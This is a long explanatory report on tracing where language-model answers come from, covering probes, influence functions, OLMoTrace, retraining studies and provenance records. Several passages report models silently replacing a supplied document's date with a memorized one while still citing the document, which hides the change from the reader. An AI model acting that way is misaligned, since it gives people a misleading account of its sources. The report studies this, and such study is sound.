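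The highest score was 0.96, for Mistral, when the probe used the state at the last token of the name. At the first generated token, before the model has written the whole name, the linear probe scored between 0.91 and 0.92. The last layer alone gave only 0.84, so earlier layers hold some of the useful information. The table gives results for the linear probe at the first generated token.

| Model | New Wikipedia passages (F1) | SQuAD (accuracy) | WebQuestions (accuracy) | Conflicts (F1) | Probe trained on conflicts, same test (F1) |
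|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.771 | 0.640 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.996 | 0.806 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.912 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.793 | 0.757 |

The last two columns compare the linear probe with Tighidet and colleagues' method on conflicts built with their procedure. The probe did better for all three models, even though it had never trained on a conflict. It did poorly on facts about companies and products, with an F1 of 0.37 for Mistral. Brink and colleagues attribute this to the probe's training data, which contained almost no facts about who owns which product.

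These results are far better than those of Trinh and colleagues, whose source labels, derived from context-attribution scores, were right about half the time. The accuracies on SQuAD and WebQuestions are less impressive than they look, because every question in a set has the same correct label. The SQuAD questions come with a passage, and the researchers kept only those the model couldn't answer without it, so the label is always "context". WebQuestions has no passages, so the label is always "memory". A classifier that only detected whether the prompt contained a passage would score 100% on both.

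### Shortcuts and decoys

To check for that shortcut, Brink and colleagues took questions that a model could answer unaided and added a random, irrelevant passage to each. The probe still labeled 92% of the answers "memory", so it isn't just detecting whether a passage is present.

A subtler shortcut is to check whether the answer's words appear in the prompt. In the Wikipedia examples, the passage contained the name whenever the correct label was "context" and never when it was "memory". Even classifiers that saw only the passage's text scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on these examples, because the two kinds of passage used slightly different vocabulary.

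The researchers therefore paired questions with decoys, which are unrelated paragraphs that happen to contain the correct answer. On Llama, the only model for which they report this test, the linear probe was right 72.4% of the time. The larger probe fell to 54.1%, close to chance, so it had apparently learned the shortcut. It had scored slightly higher than the linear probe on the original examples, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

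The linear probe's 72.4% is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't verify that the paragraphs were irrelevant, and Kortukov and colleagues found that a name in even an unrelated paragraph can influence a model. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be cases in which the supposedly irrelevant paragraph did help produce the answer.

### When both sources contain the answer

Brink and colleagues also took SQuAD questions that the models could answer without the passage and asked them again with the passage included. The probe labeled 87.1% of the answers "context". They conclude that models "overwhelmingly default to the contextual channel" when either source could supply the answer.

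The result rules out the possibility that the probe learned only whether a fact was familiar to the model. This was a concern because the model knew every name labeled "memory" in the training examples and none labeled "context". A probe that had learned only familiarity would have labeled most of the overlap cases "memory".

But the conclusion about models depends entirely on the probe, and there are no correct labels to check it against. In the other tests, the researchers knew which source the model had used because they had made the other source unavailable or irrelevant. Strictly, the 87.1% means that the model's state was more like the states recorded when it had to read an answer than those recorded when it had to recall one.

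That would happen if the model copied the answer from the passage, but also if the probe detects whether the passage answers the question, regardless of what the model does with it. The training examples can't separate these explanations, because the passage contained a usable answer in exactly the cases where the model had to use it. The decoy test can't either, because a decoy contains the right words without answering the question.

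Jin's experiment with GPT-2 XL favors copying, because the model copied a capital from a correct sentence even though it could have recalled the capital without it. But the experiment tested only one small model and one kind of fact. A better check would be to block the model's attention to the passage in the overlap cases and see whether answers labeled "context" lose more probability than those labeled "memory".

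The probe also can't represent a mixture of the two sources, because it only chooses between two labels. A mixture seems possible, given the finding that the two kinds of knowledge pass through largely separate attention heads. A probability of 0.9 for "context" means the probe is fairly confident in that label, not that the passage supplied 90% of the answer.

Asking a model where its answer came from is no substitute for a probe. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found that four open models' reports of their sources depended on internal state left over from answering, not on the document still in the context. They did not establish how accurate such reports are.

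### Where a probe can be used

A probe needs the model's hidden states, so outsiders can't use one on a commercial model whose weights are private. It also works only for the model it was trained on, and updating the model can require new examples and a new probe.

The method takes little money or computing time for anyone who has the model's weights. Adding Qwen to the experiment cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees, and the work on each model took about 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The probe trains in under a minute and adds almost no computation to each answer, because the model computes the states anyway.

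These labels could be used to warn readers when an answer seems to come from the wrong source. In tests on SQuAD, answers labeled "context" when the passage was irrelevant had an error rate up to about 70% higher than answers with the expected label. The error rate was about 30% higher for answers labeled "memory" when the model needed the passage. Many answers with the expected label were still wrong.

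The method suits short factual answers, where there is a name at which to read the state. Brink and colleagues found that it works less well on more natural text with no clear name to examine, and much of a typical answer written from documents is text of this kind. Even a correct label of "context" or "memory" gives only the type of source, not the specific supplied passage or training text.

### Influence functions

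Training-data attribution estimates which training texts influenced a given output. The ideal experiment would be to remove one text from the training data, train the model again from the beginning and see how the output changes. With billions of texts, this is impossible to do for each one. Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, the influence of a training text z on an output z′ is

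I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each part has a fairly concrete meaning:

- L is the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training text. It has one number for each of the model's weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the gradient describes what the model would learn from the text.
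- ∇L(z′) is the same list for the output, such as the sentence about the 717's seats.
- H is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column per weight. It describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. It reduces the effect of changes that the rest of the training data strongly resists and increases the effect of changes that it barely resists.

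Removing the text z would shift the weights by about H⁻¹∇L(z), divided by the number of training texts. The text's score is the dot product of that shift and the gradient of the output's loss, which estimates how much the output's loss would change. A positive score means the model would have predicted the output less well without the text.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient for the seat sentence is (2, 1). Training text A has the gradient (2, 0) and text B has (0, 3). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 2 = 4 and B scores 1 × 3 = 3. Now suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, with Hessian values of 4 and 1. Dividing by these values reduces A's score to 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and leaves B's at 3. B ranks higher because the other training texts constrain the first weight more strongly, so A has less effect on it.

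For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates or ignores it. The simplest compares gradients directly, while others estimate the Hessian from compressed gradients or build an approximation from small matrices for each layer.

The theory also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. The usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. The ideal experiment isn't entirely reliable either, because training the same model twice with different random choices can change its output by more than a single text does.

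### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The researchers cautioned that these models were smaller than the assistant whose answers they studied, and that their analysis covered only the initial training. It could help explain how a response became possible, but not why the finished assistant gave it. Such work could search only a small sample of the training text.

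Another approach, called fact tracing, tests attribution methods on cases with known answers. In the version *TRAK* (2023) uses, researchers train a model further on short summaries and keep the facts it gets right after this training but not before. The attribution method then has to find the summaries that express those facts.

A good score on a small test can be misleading. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested TRAK's method with 300 wrong candidates per question. It got a ranking score of 0.401, where 1 would mean that a correct text always came first. When they searched all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, the score fell to 0.001.

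Their own method, TrackStar, covered a complete training corpus. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores it, so later searches don't have to compute it again. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same length, because long passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highest for unrelated questions.

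The researchers then took the ten best passages for each of 5,415 facts and used a separate program to judge whether any of them stated the fact. To test whether the passages affected the model, they gave the finished model one more training step on a single passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, and with Gecko, which compares texts by meaning.

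| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Ordinary search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, while TrackStar was much better at finding passages that make the model more likely to state it. Poor search results don't fully explain TrackStar's advantage. In a smaller collection with labeled sentences, training on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

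The distinction between corroborative and contributive attribution also applies to training texts. The text a reader would want cited may not be the one that contributed most to the answer. The measurement favors TrackStar, though, because the gradients TrackStar compares also determine the effect of the next training step. If the model learned a fact from a text early in training, another step on that text may change the finished model little.

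The influential passages give some idea of how models arrive at facts. When asked where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The highest-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, an Ethiopian-born professor, so the model may have guessed from the first name. For the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, so Dutch was a reasonable inference. But some matches were useless. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was a page about a podcast on comics.

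The two kinds of attribution agreed more closely in larger models and later in training, but the gap remained wide even in the largest model Chang and colleagues tested. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also describes the gap as narrowing with scale.

### Retraining without the evidence

Influence functions are supposed to predict how a model would differ if it were trained on different text, and one extra training step is a weak substitute for running that experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues came closer by training models with and without the evidence for certain facts. Their models were based on GPT-2 and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

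For the version trained on Wikipedia, the researchers tested 3,221 facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. To get a fact right, the model had to prefer the right answer to a list of alternatives in three wordings. It got 20.5% right, or about 660. For those facts, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities, along with sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. They then trained a new model on the remaining text.

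The new model failed on only 261 of the 660 facts, so it still got about 60% of them right without the sentences that were expected to teach them. Its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points because it also correctly answered some questions that the original model had missed. For example, with Warsaw largely gone from the training data, the model could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

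The surviving facts may have remained because the filter, which matched names, aliases and words for nationalities, missed some mentions. The model was also choosing from a list, so it could have succeeded by eliminating unlikely answers or relying on general associations. Either way, finding sentences that state a fact doesn't show that the model needed them.

The researchers then tested whether influence functions could find the evidence for the facts that did disappear. This should be the easiest case, because retraining had shown that the deleted text mattered. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, at most 26% mentioned both entities for the model trained on Wikipedia, and at most 35% for the model trained on a mixed collection of public texts. The researchers searched only five million sentences from the corpus, with the deleted ones added back, so finding the evidence in a complete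 corpus would probably be harder.

In the Wikipedia version, 66% of the sentences that one of the best methods ranked highest mentioned only one of the two entities. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers suspect that scaling all gradients to the same length, which helps with long passages, gives too much weight to a name in a very short text.

The percentages are low partly because the definition of success was strict. A sentence counted as a hit only if it mentioned both entities, although the filter had also deleted sentences mentioning one rare entity. Some sentences counted as misses may therefore have contributed to what the model learned. Influence functions did better on some points of grammar. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top sentences showed the right pattern.

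Testing influence scores against retraining takes a lot of computing time, even with small models. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, and they trained each model with only one random seed. A similar study of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), used about 5,700 GPU-hours on such checks. Software for computing influence scores has become easier to obtain. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library, can score individual tokens and run across several machines. It can't follow the separate components, called experts, in recent versions of models that send each token through only part of the network.

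### Matching words in an open corpus

Searching the training data for the model's exact words takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. The training data for the largest of the three models it covers contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, about 800 times the largest corpus in the retraining experiments.

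OLMoTrace works on a finished answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones. To do this, it multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest values. An answer of 458 tokens, the average length in their tests, would keep 23.
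3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the answer as the query.

The system is fast because it searches an index built in advance, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match for the words starting at some point in the answer, the software looks up where those words would belong in the list and checks the entries on either side. The main steps took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

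In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found training documents containing the same words. A reader can open these documents and often find the web page they came from. But the researchers warn that the documents are not causes of the output or citations for it. The model could have learned the date from a page that phrased it differently, and a matching page could be wrong. When GPT-4o graded how relevant OLMoTrace's documents were to the conversation on a scale from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

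Exact matching also misses text the model has rephrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens but scored about 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks a match, leaving short fragments that many programs share.

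OLMoTrace compares an answer with the training data but doesn't check the context, so it can't separate memory from context when the same text is in both. If a user supplies a Wikipedia article that is also in the training data and the model quotes it, the quotation will match the training data even though the model copied it from the context. For answers written from supplied documents, a reader who took OLMoTrace's highlights as a sign of memory would therefore often be wrong.

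An open corpus lets researchers check what a model could have learned. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from OLMo 2's training text and from events after its release. The 32-billion-weight version answered 80% to 83% of the first group correctly and about 44% of the second. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers removed questions about later events that any of their three models had answered correctly without seeing the choices. The experiment shows that exposure matters, but not that a correct answer came from the particular text used to write the question.

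### Closed corpora, repeated facts and inferences

Outsiders can't run any of these searches without the training data, which few developers publish. Liu and colleagues point out that their method would work for any provider with access to its own training data, so the obstacle is partly what companies choose to disclose. Finding a matching page on the public web doesn't show that the model trained on it.

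Repeated facts are hard to trace even when the corpus is open. Suppose 2,000 training documents give the 717's seat count. Removing any one of them would probably change nothing, so the ideal experiment behind influence functions would give each a score near zero, even though the model learned the figure from the group. Leave-one-out scoring has the same weakness when several supplied passages contain the same answer. Researchers can score or remove groups of texts, but they must first know which texts belong together.

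The repetition may also be necessary for learning the fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained models on artificial data and found that they stored facts in an easily retrievable form only if the training text expressed each fact in varied ways. If a model learned the fact this way, its ability to answer comes from the texts in combination, so listing all 2,000 would be accurate but would not identify a single source.

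Common facts can also be hard to trace. Chang and colleagues found that, for the most frequent facts, fewer of the influential passages stated the fact or even mentioned its subject. They suggest that the model learns such facts early in training, after which the gradients for them become very small. For example, the model correctly answered where the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, but the top passage was about a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam.

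Supplied documents could cause a similar problem. If a passage makes an answer almost certain, the answer's loss and gradient are close to zero. An influence function computed with the passage in the prompt would then give low scores to all training texts, including those that taught the model the same fact. Scaling the gradients to equal length would still produce a ranking, but it would hide how small the gradients were originally. Chang and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method on questions without documents, so their results don't show how it behaves when documents are supplied.

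Some answers aren't stated in any text. If a model calculates that three full flights on a 717 carry 351 people, that fact may appear nowhere in its training data or its context. Influence functions might return pages about the aircraft and examples of multiplication, and both could have contributed. A verbatim search could find the number 351 in an unrelated document. Some text could plausibly state the poet's native language, but the passage that TrackStar found supports that answer only when combined with the fact that people born in Amsterdam usually speak Dutch.

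## Whether every answer has a part without a traceable origin

Repeated facts, inferences and private training data all make answers hard to trace. A more sweeping argument is that tracing must fail for some part of every answer, even a short one written from a single document. Part of an answer has a traceable origin if someone can identify the text it came from and show that it came from there. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

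1. Every token of an answer depends on the model's weights.
2. The weights keep no record of which training text contributed what.
3. Methods that score the context hold the weights fixed, so they can't credit the weights with anything.
4. Therefore, some part of every answer has no traceable origin.

The premises are close to true, but the conclusion follows only if "depends on" and "comes from" mean the same thing.

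### Depending on the weights and coming from them

A model's weights are used to compute every token it generates, but an answer can also contain text the model didn't generate. For example, a system can have the model pick a sentence by number and then use ordinary software to copy that sentence from the supplied text. The weights then affect which sentence appears, but not its wording.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) states a strong version of the second premise, that current models don't keep, and generally can't recover, a mapping from stretches of their output to the documents that supported them. That is accurate for ordinary training, but developers could train models differently. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes giving each training document an identifier, then training the model further to include the source's identifier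 with its response. The test used documents from the initial training that were not in the further training. The model still predicts the identifier from its weights and can get it wrong, but a reader can look it up.

The third premise is accurate but covers only one family of methods. Influence functions and OLMoTrace look for an answer's origin in the training data, although so far they produce candidate texts rather than proof. The argument therefore needs another premise, that no method can trace the origin. This is currently true of most answers from most models, but it doesn't follow from the other three premises.

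The larger problem is that an answer can depend on something without originating from it. A photocopy depends on the copier's lens and toner, but its text comes from the original page. If having an untraceable part only means depending on weights that nobody can itemize, then every token has one, including the period at the end of a sentence, and the conclusion would be true but trivial.

The word "part" also needs a definition, and it has to mean something a reader can point to. It can't mean a percentage of the answer, because there are several ways to split credit for a single word between context and memory, as in the example of the two engines.

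### Wording, claims and choices

A reader might ask about the origin of an answer's wording, its factual claims, or the choice of what to include, omit or correct. The claims can stay the same when the wording changes.

Suppose an airline employee gives a model an unpublished memo about the company's Boeing 717s. It includes an instruction to crews, a table of passenger numbers for three flights (98, 104 and 87), and a statement that the 717 first flew in 1989 (it actually first flew in 1998). The table below traces six answers the model might write. "Open" means that neither the memo nor the employee's request settles the matter.

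| Answer | Wording | Factual claim | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the instruction | Memo | Memo | Open, unless the employee requested that sentence |
| French translation of the whole memo | Open within limits | Memo | Request |
| Three-sentence summary | Mostly open | Memo | Open |
| Total number of passengers, 289 | Almost no choice | Follows from three numbers in the memo | Request |
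| Added fact that a 717 can carry up to 117 passengers | Open | Not in the memo | Open |
| Silent correction of 1989 to 1998 | Memo, apart from the year | Not in the memo | Open |

The argument fails for the quotation's wording and claim. The employee can find the sentence in the memo, and a model is very unlikely to produce a long, identical sentence from an unpublished document without copying it. If the employee asked for that particular sentence, the choice of sentence is also traceable, since the request is part of the context.

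The French wording of the translation has no source in the memo. The model learned French from a huge number of sentences, and nobody could say which of them led it to use "équipage" for "crew". This matters little to most readers, who want to know whether the translation is right and can compare it with the original. If the model translates "must" as "peut" (may) instead of "doit", the error changes the claim, but readers will find it by making the same comparison.

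The total is also traceable, although 289 doesn't appear in the memo, because the employee can check it by adding the three numbers. The ability to add came from training, but that matters as little as the origin of "équipage". A good reference would point to the three cells, not the whole memo. Silvello (2026) likewise argues in *Data Citation for Large Language Models* that a citation to a dataset should identify the subset a model used, which, to his knowledge, current systems don't support.

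Models also seem to document inferences less well than quotations. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write an answer with a structured record of the sources for each sentence. The models did well with quotations but struggled when a sentence required an inference from the source.

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still reflect an untraceable choice about what to leave out. Suppose the memo requires a check before every winter flight and the summary omits it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that could reveal the omission by splitting the source papers and the answer into separate claims and matching them, so that unmatched claims in the papers stand out. The interface would not show why the model left the check out. If the employee had asked for the three most important points, that request would explain the summary's length but not why the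 model chose those three.

The argument works best for the added fact and the silent correction. The number 117 isn't in the memo, so the model must have remembered it from its training data, inferred it or made it up, and finding the number in an open corpus wouldn't settle which. Likewise, the model could have remembered the corrected year or guessed that someone had swapped two digits.

The silent correction is the most misleading of the six answers. If the answer cites the memo after "1998", an employee who doesn't open the memo will assume it gives that year, and may never learn that it contains an error.

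### How often models replace a document's date

The value-swapping experiment by Abbas and colleagues, which mostly used false dates, gives some idea of how often models make such silent corrections. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory, depending on the model.

The rate depended on how wrong the new date was:

| False date differs from the real one by | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
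|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main experiment) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Both models gave the date they had memorized more often when the document's date was less plausible. That is sensible if the goal is a true answer, but it means the employee would be most likely to get a correction without being told of it when the memo contains an obvious error, which is also when the airline would most want to know about the error.

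The citations didn't reveal the substitution. In the four models with 3 billion or more weights, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory came with a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. More generally, *ProvenAI* (2026) notes that a citation indicates "claimed use, not confirmed influence".

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave both the passage's value and its own, and added that the source seemed wrong. Llama 3.1 8B did this five times, Qwen2.5 7B once, and the smaller models never did. Abbas and colleagues count these 140 answers as following the passage. Without them, Qwen2.5 14B's share of claims from memory would be 56 out of 280, or 20%, instead of 13.3%. An open correction shows the reader that the second value isn't from the document, but it doesn't identify the training text.

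### Whether support is enough

One could object that a claim's origin doesn't matter if the reader can check the claim. If the employee finds a reliable reference book that gives 1998 as the year of the first flight, it makes no difference how the model arrived at the year.

A passage that agrees with a single claim can be evidence that the claim is true, even if the model did not get the claim from that passage. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they write that such a passage lacks "confirmatory power". A reliable book is evidence about the aircraft whether or not the model read it. The evidence is weaker if the model picked the only one of five passages that agreed with its memory, which is a reason to read the other four as well.

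Silvello lists three functions of citation in scholarly work: verification, credit and provenance. Support serves only verification. It doesn't show, for example, whether the person who compiled a dataset deserves credit for an answer, or what will happen when the documents change. If the airline corrects a seat count in its memo, a model that had been answering from memory might keep giving the old number, even though its earlier citations all passed the check.

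Checking an answer for support also can't reveal an omission, because the checker examines only what the answer contains. The summary that leaves out the winter check would get a perfect score. This is probably the best reply to the objection.

Readers often don't check citations. Silvello cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people placed too much trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. The automatic checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or the supplied passages.

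They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, so the support check passes. This applies to unaltered documents that agree with the model's memory, where even a perfect checker would approve the citation whichever source the model had used. It doesn't fit their experiment, because they had removed the remembered value from the passages. None of the 35 passages that Qwen2.5 7B cited for claims from memory contained the value in the answer, so a competent checker should have rejected all 35. Theirs gave these claims a higher average support score (0.329) than claims that came from the passages (0.214). The checkers were bad at noticing a wrong date, which a person who opened the passage could see.

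### Quotations that match two texts

Another objection is that an exact quotation is traceable no matter what produced it, because anyone can find the same words in the same order in the document.

The airline's memo was unpublished, so a quotation from it could only have come from the supplied copy. If the model has memorized a Wikipedia article and is also given a copy, a quotation from the article matches both. Under W3C's definition (discussed below), a quotation derives from the text that someone copied, so the two copies would be different origins. But they are identical, and the reader has one of them. Not knowing which copy the model used would probably harm no reader, except perhaps a researcher who wants to know whether the model uses the documents it is given.

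The objection therefore succeeds for wording, and forced quotation is a good way to make wording traceable. The best reply concerns where a quotation starts and stops. Suppose one sentence of the memo allows crews to skip the second inspection, and the next limits this to flights under an hour. A model that quotes only the first sentence reproduces it exactly but misleads the reader, and no identifiable text accounts for the decision to stop there.

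### Better training-data attribution

The argument might also hold only for now. Training-data attribution is improving, and a future method might identify the texts behind a fact the model added as reliably as a search finds a quotation.

Some memorized facts could be traced to an origin. Suppose only one page in an open corpus gives the number of 717s that a small airline owned in a certain year, and a model trained without that page can't state the number. That would be strong evidence that the page is the origin. Sindlinger and colleagues have done this kind of retraining with small models, but most of the facts they tested could still be recalled without the relevant sentences in the training data.

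Silvello calls citing training data realistic only for open models with documented training corpora, and he points out that existing methods don't produce anything like a scholarly citation. In his account, a real training-data citation would map an output to the training items that shaped it and give each item a weight. A better method could supply accurate weights, but the answer would still depend on just as many texts. A widely repeated fact such as the seat count would still have a long list of sources, and the list for the French wording or the sense of what belongs in a summary might cover a large part of the corpus.

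A list like that could help divide payments among publishers. It wouldn't be an origin in the sense the argument uses, because a reader couldn't open any particular text and see where the choice came from. Better attribution would therefore help mainly with tracing rare facts, and much less with tracing wording and choices.

### People who mix reading and memory

People also blend what they have just read with what they already knew. A historian who summarizes a letter draws on years of other reading to decide what matters in it, and couldn't list the books she relied on. Records of which sources a person used can also be guesses. W3C's example of a primary source is the journal of a pharmacist in Napoleon's army, which Charles Joseph Minard "probably used" for his 1869 map of the march on Russia.

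A part of an answer that can't be traced is therefore not a defect in itself, and it would be unreasonable to demand a source for every choice a model makes. In one respect, models are easier to trace than people. A researcher can run a model again without the memo, or with a different date in it, and compare the answers, but can't remove the letter from the historian's memory.

The comparison with a historian is weaker in other respects. A historian can usually tell a colleague that a date came from another book, not the letter. People sometimes get this wrong, but readers have some experience of how far to trust them. A model can also be asked where a claim came from, but nobody has established that its answers are accurate. Readers expect a historian to add knowledge, while someone using a tool sold for answering questions about company documents may reasonably expect the answers to come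 from those documents. The best reply is therefore that it is acceptable for people to blend their own knowledge with a source when the reader expects it or when they mark the additions.

### What existing records can hold

If nobody can recover the origin of a sentence afterward, software could perhaps record it when the model writes the answer. Standards for such records already exist. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium, is a general model for describing where data, documents and other things came from. It has three basic types:

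- An entity is a thing, such as the memo or the answer.
- An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as generating the answer.
- An agent is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for an activity.

A derivation connects two entities. W3C defines it as the transformation of one entity into another, an update that results in a new one, or the construction of a new entity based on an existing one. Quotation is a special kind of derivation, in which someone copies some or all of the earlier entity. An entity can be as small as a paragraph, so software could record that one sentence came from the memo:

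wasDerivedFrom(sentence-3, memo)

A reader of a blended answer would want to know what each part was derived from, but W3C explains that its provenance standard doesn't specify when a derivation exists and leaves people to determine this by other means. A derivation requires the earlier entity to have influenced the result, not just to have been used in making it. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint while making a picture but never applies it to the canvas, so the picture normally wouldn't count as derived from the paint.

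Provenance software can record that a model received a memo in its context, but it can't determine whether the memo influenced a particular sentence and should be listed as a source for it. The software could safely record that the answer derives from the model's weights and the weights from the training corpus, but this is true of every sentence the model writes.

*Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), describes a newer kind of record called a Content Credential, which is signed and accompanies an image, document, audio file or video. A credential can name the AI model and list what went into it, including the prompt, reference files and settings. It can also identify a training dataset by its hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. The paper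 describes such inputs as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation", meaning that the list shows what the model received but not which part of the output came from which input.

A credential can also mark regions of a file. In one of C2PA's examples, the record for a PDF shows that an AI writing assistant generated paragraphs 3 to 5 of a section. The record doesn't distinguish what the assistant remembered from what it read. Credentials can mark a region of an input as well, so a developer could probably link a paragraph of the answer to a paragraph of the memo. The software would still need a way to determine whether that link was real. The signature makes later tampering evident, but it doesn't show that the record was correct when it was signed.

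Records of training data are much coarser. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies report the total amount of training text as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

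Companies don't have to list individual works or the exact mix of sources. For commercially licensed data, they need to state only that they have licenses and what kinds of content those licenses cover. The employee could learn from the summary that the model was trained on a certain encyclopedia's website, but not whether the training data included the page on the 717, let alone whether the model learned the number 117 from that page.

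The mandatory part of the summary also leaves out documents that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The Commission acknowledges that these documents may significantly influence the output, and lets companies describe them voluntarily. Even complete records would therefore list the supplied documents separately from the broad training sources, and neither list would be linked to specific sentences in an answer.

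*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries of training content as of January 12, 2026, none of them from the major providers. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule requiring them on August 2, 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The version that survives

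Some answers can be traced completely, unless "origin" includes everything the answer depends on. When software copies a sentence at the user's request, the wording, the claim and the choice of sentence all have traceable origins. The same is true of a total that the user requested and can recompute.

Most answers longer than a sentence or two probably have a part whose origin can't currently be traced, because few requests specify everything. When the request and the supplied documents leave something open, such as which points to include, whether to add a fact or whether to correct a date, a conventionally trained model makes the choice using its weights. Outside experiments with small open models, nobody can currently show which training text that choice came from.
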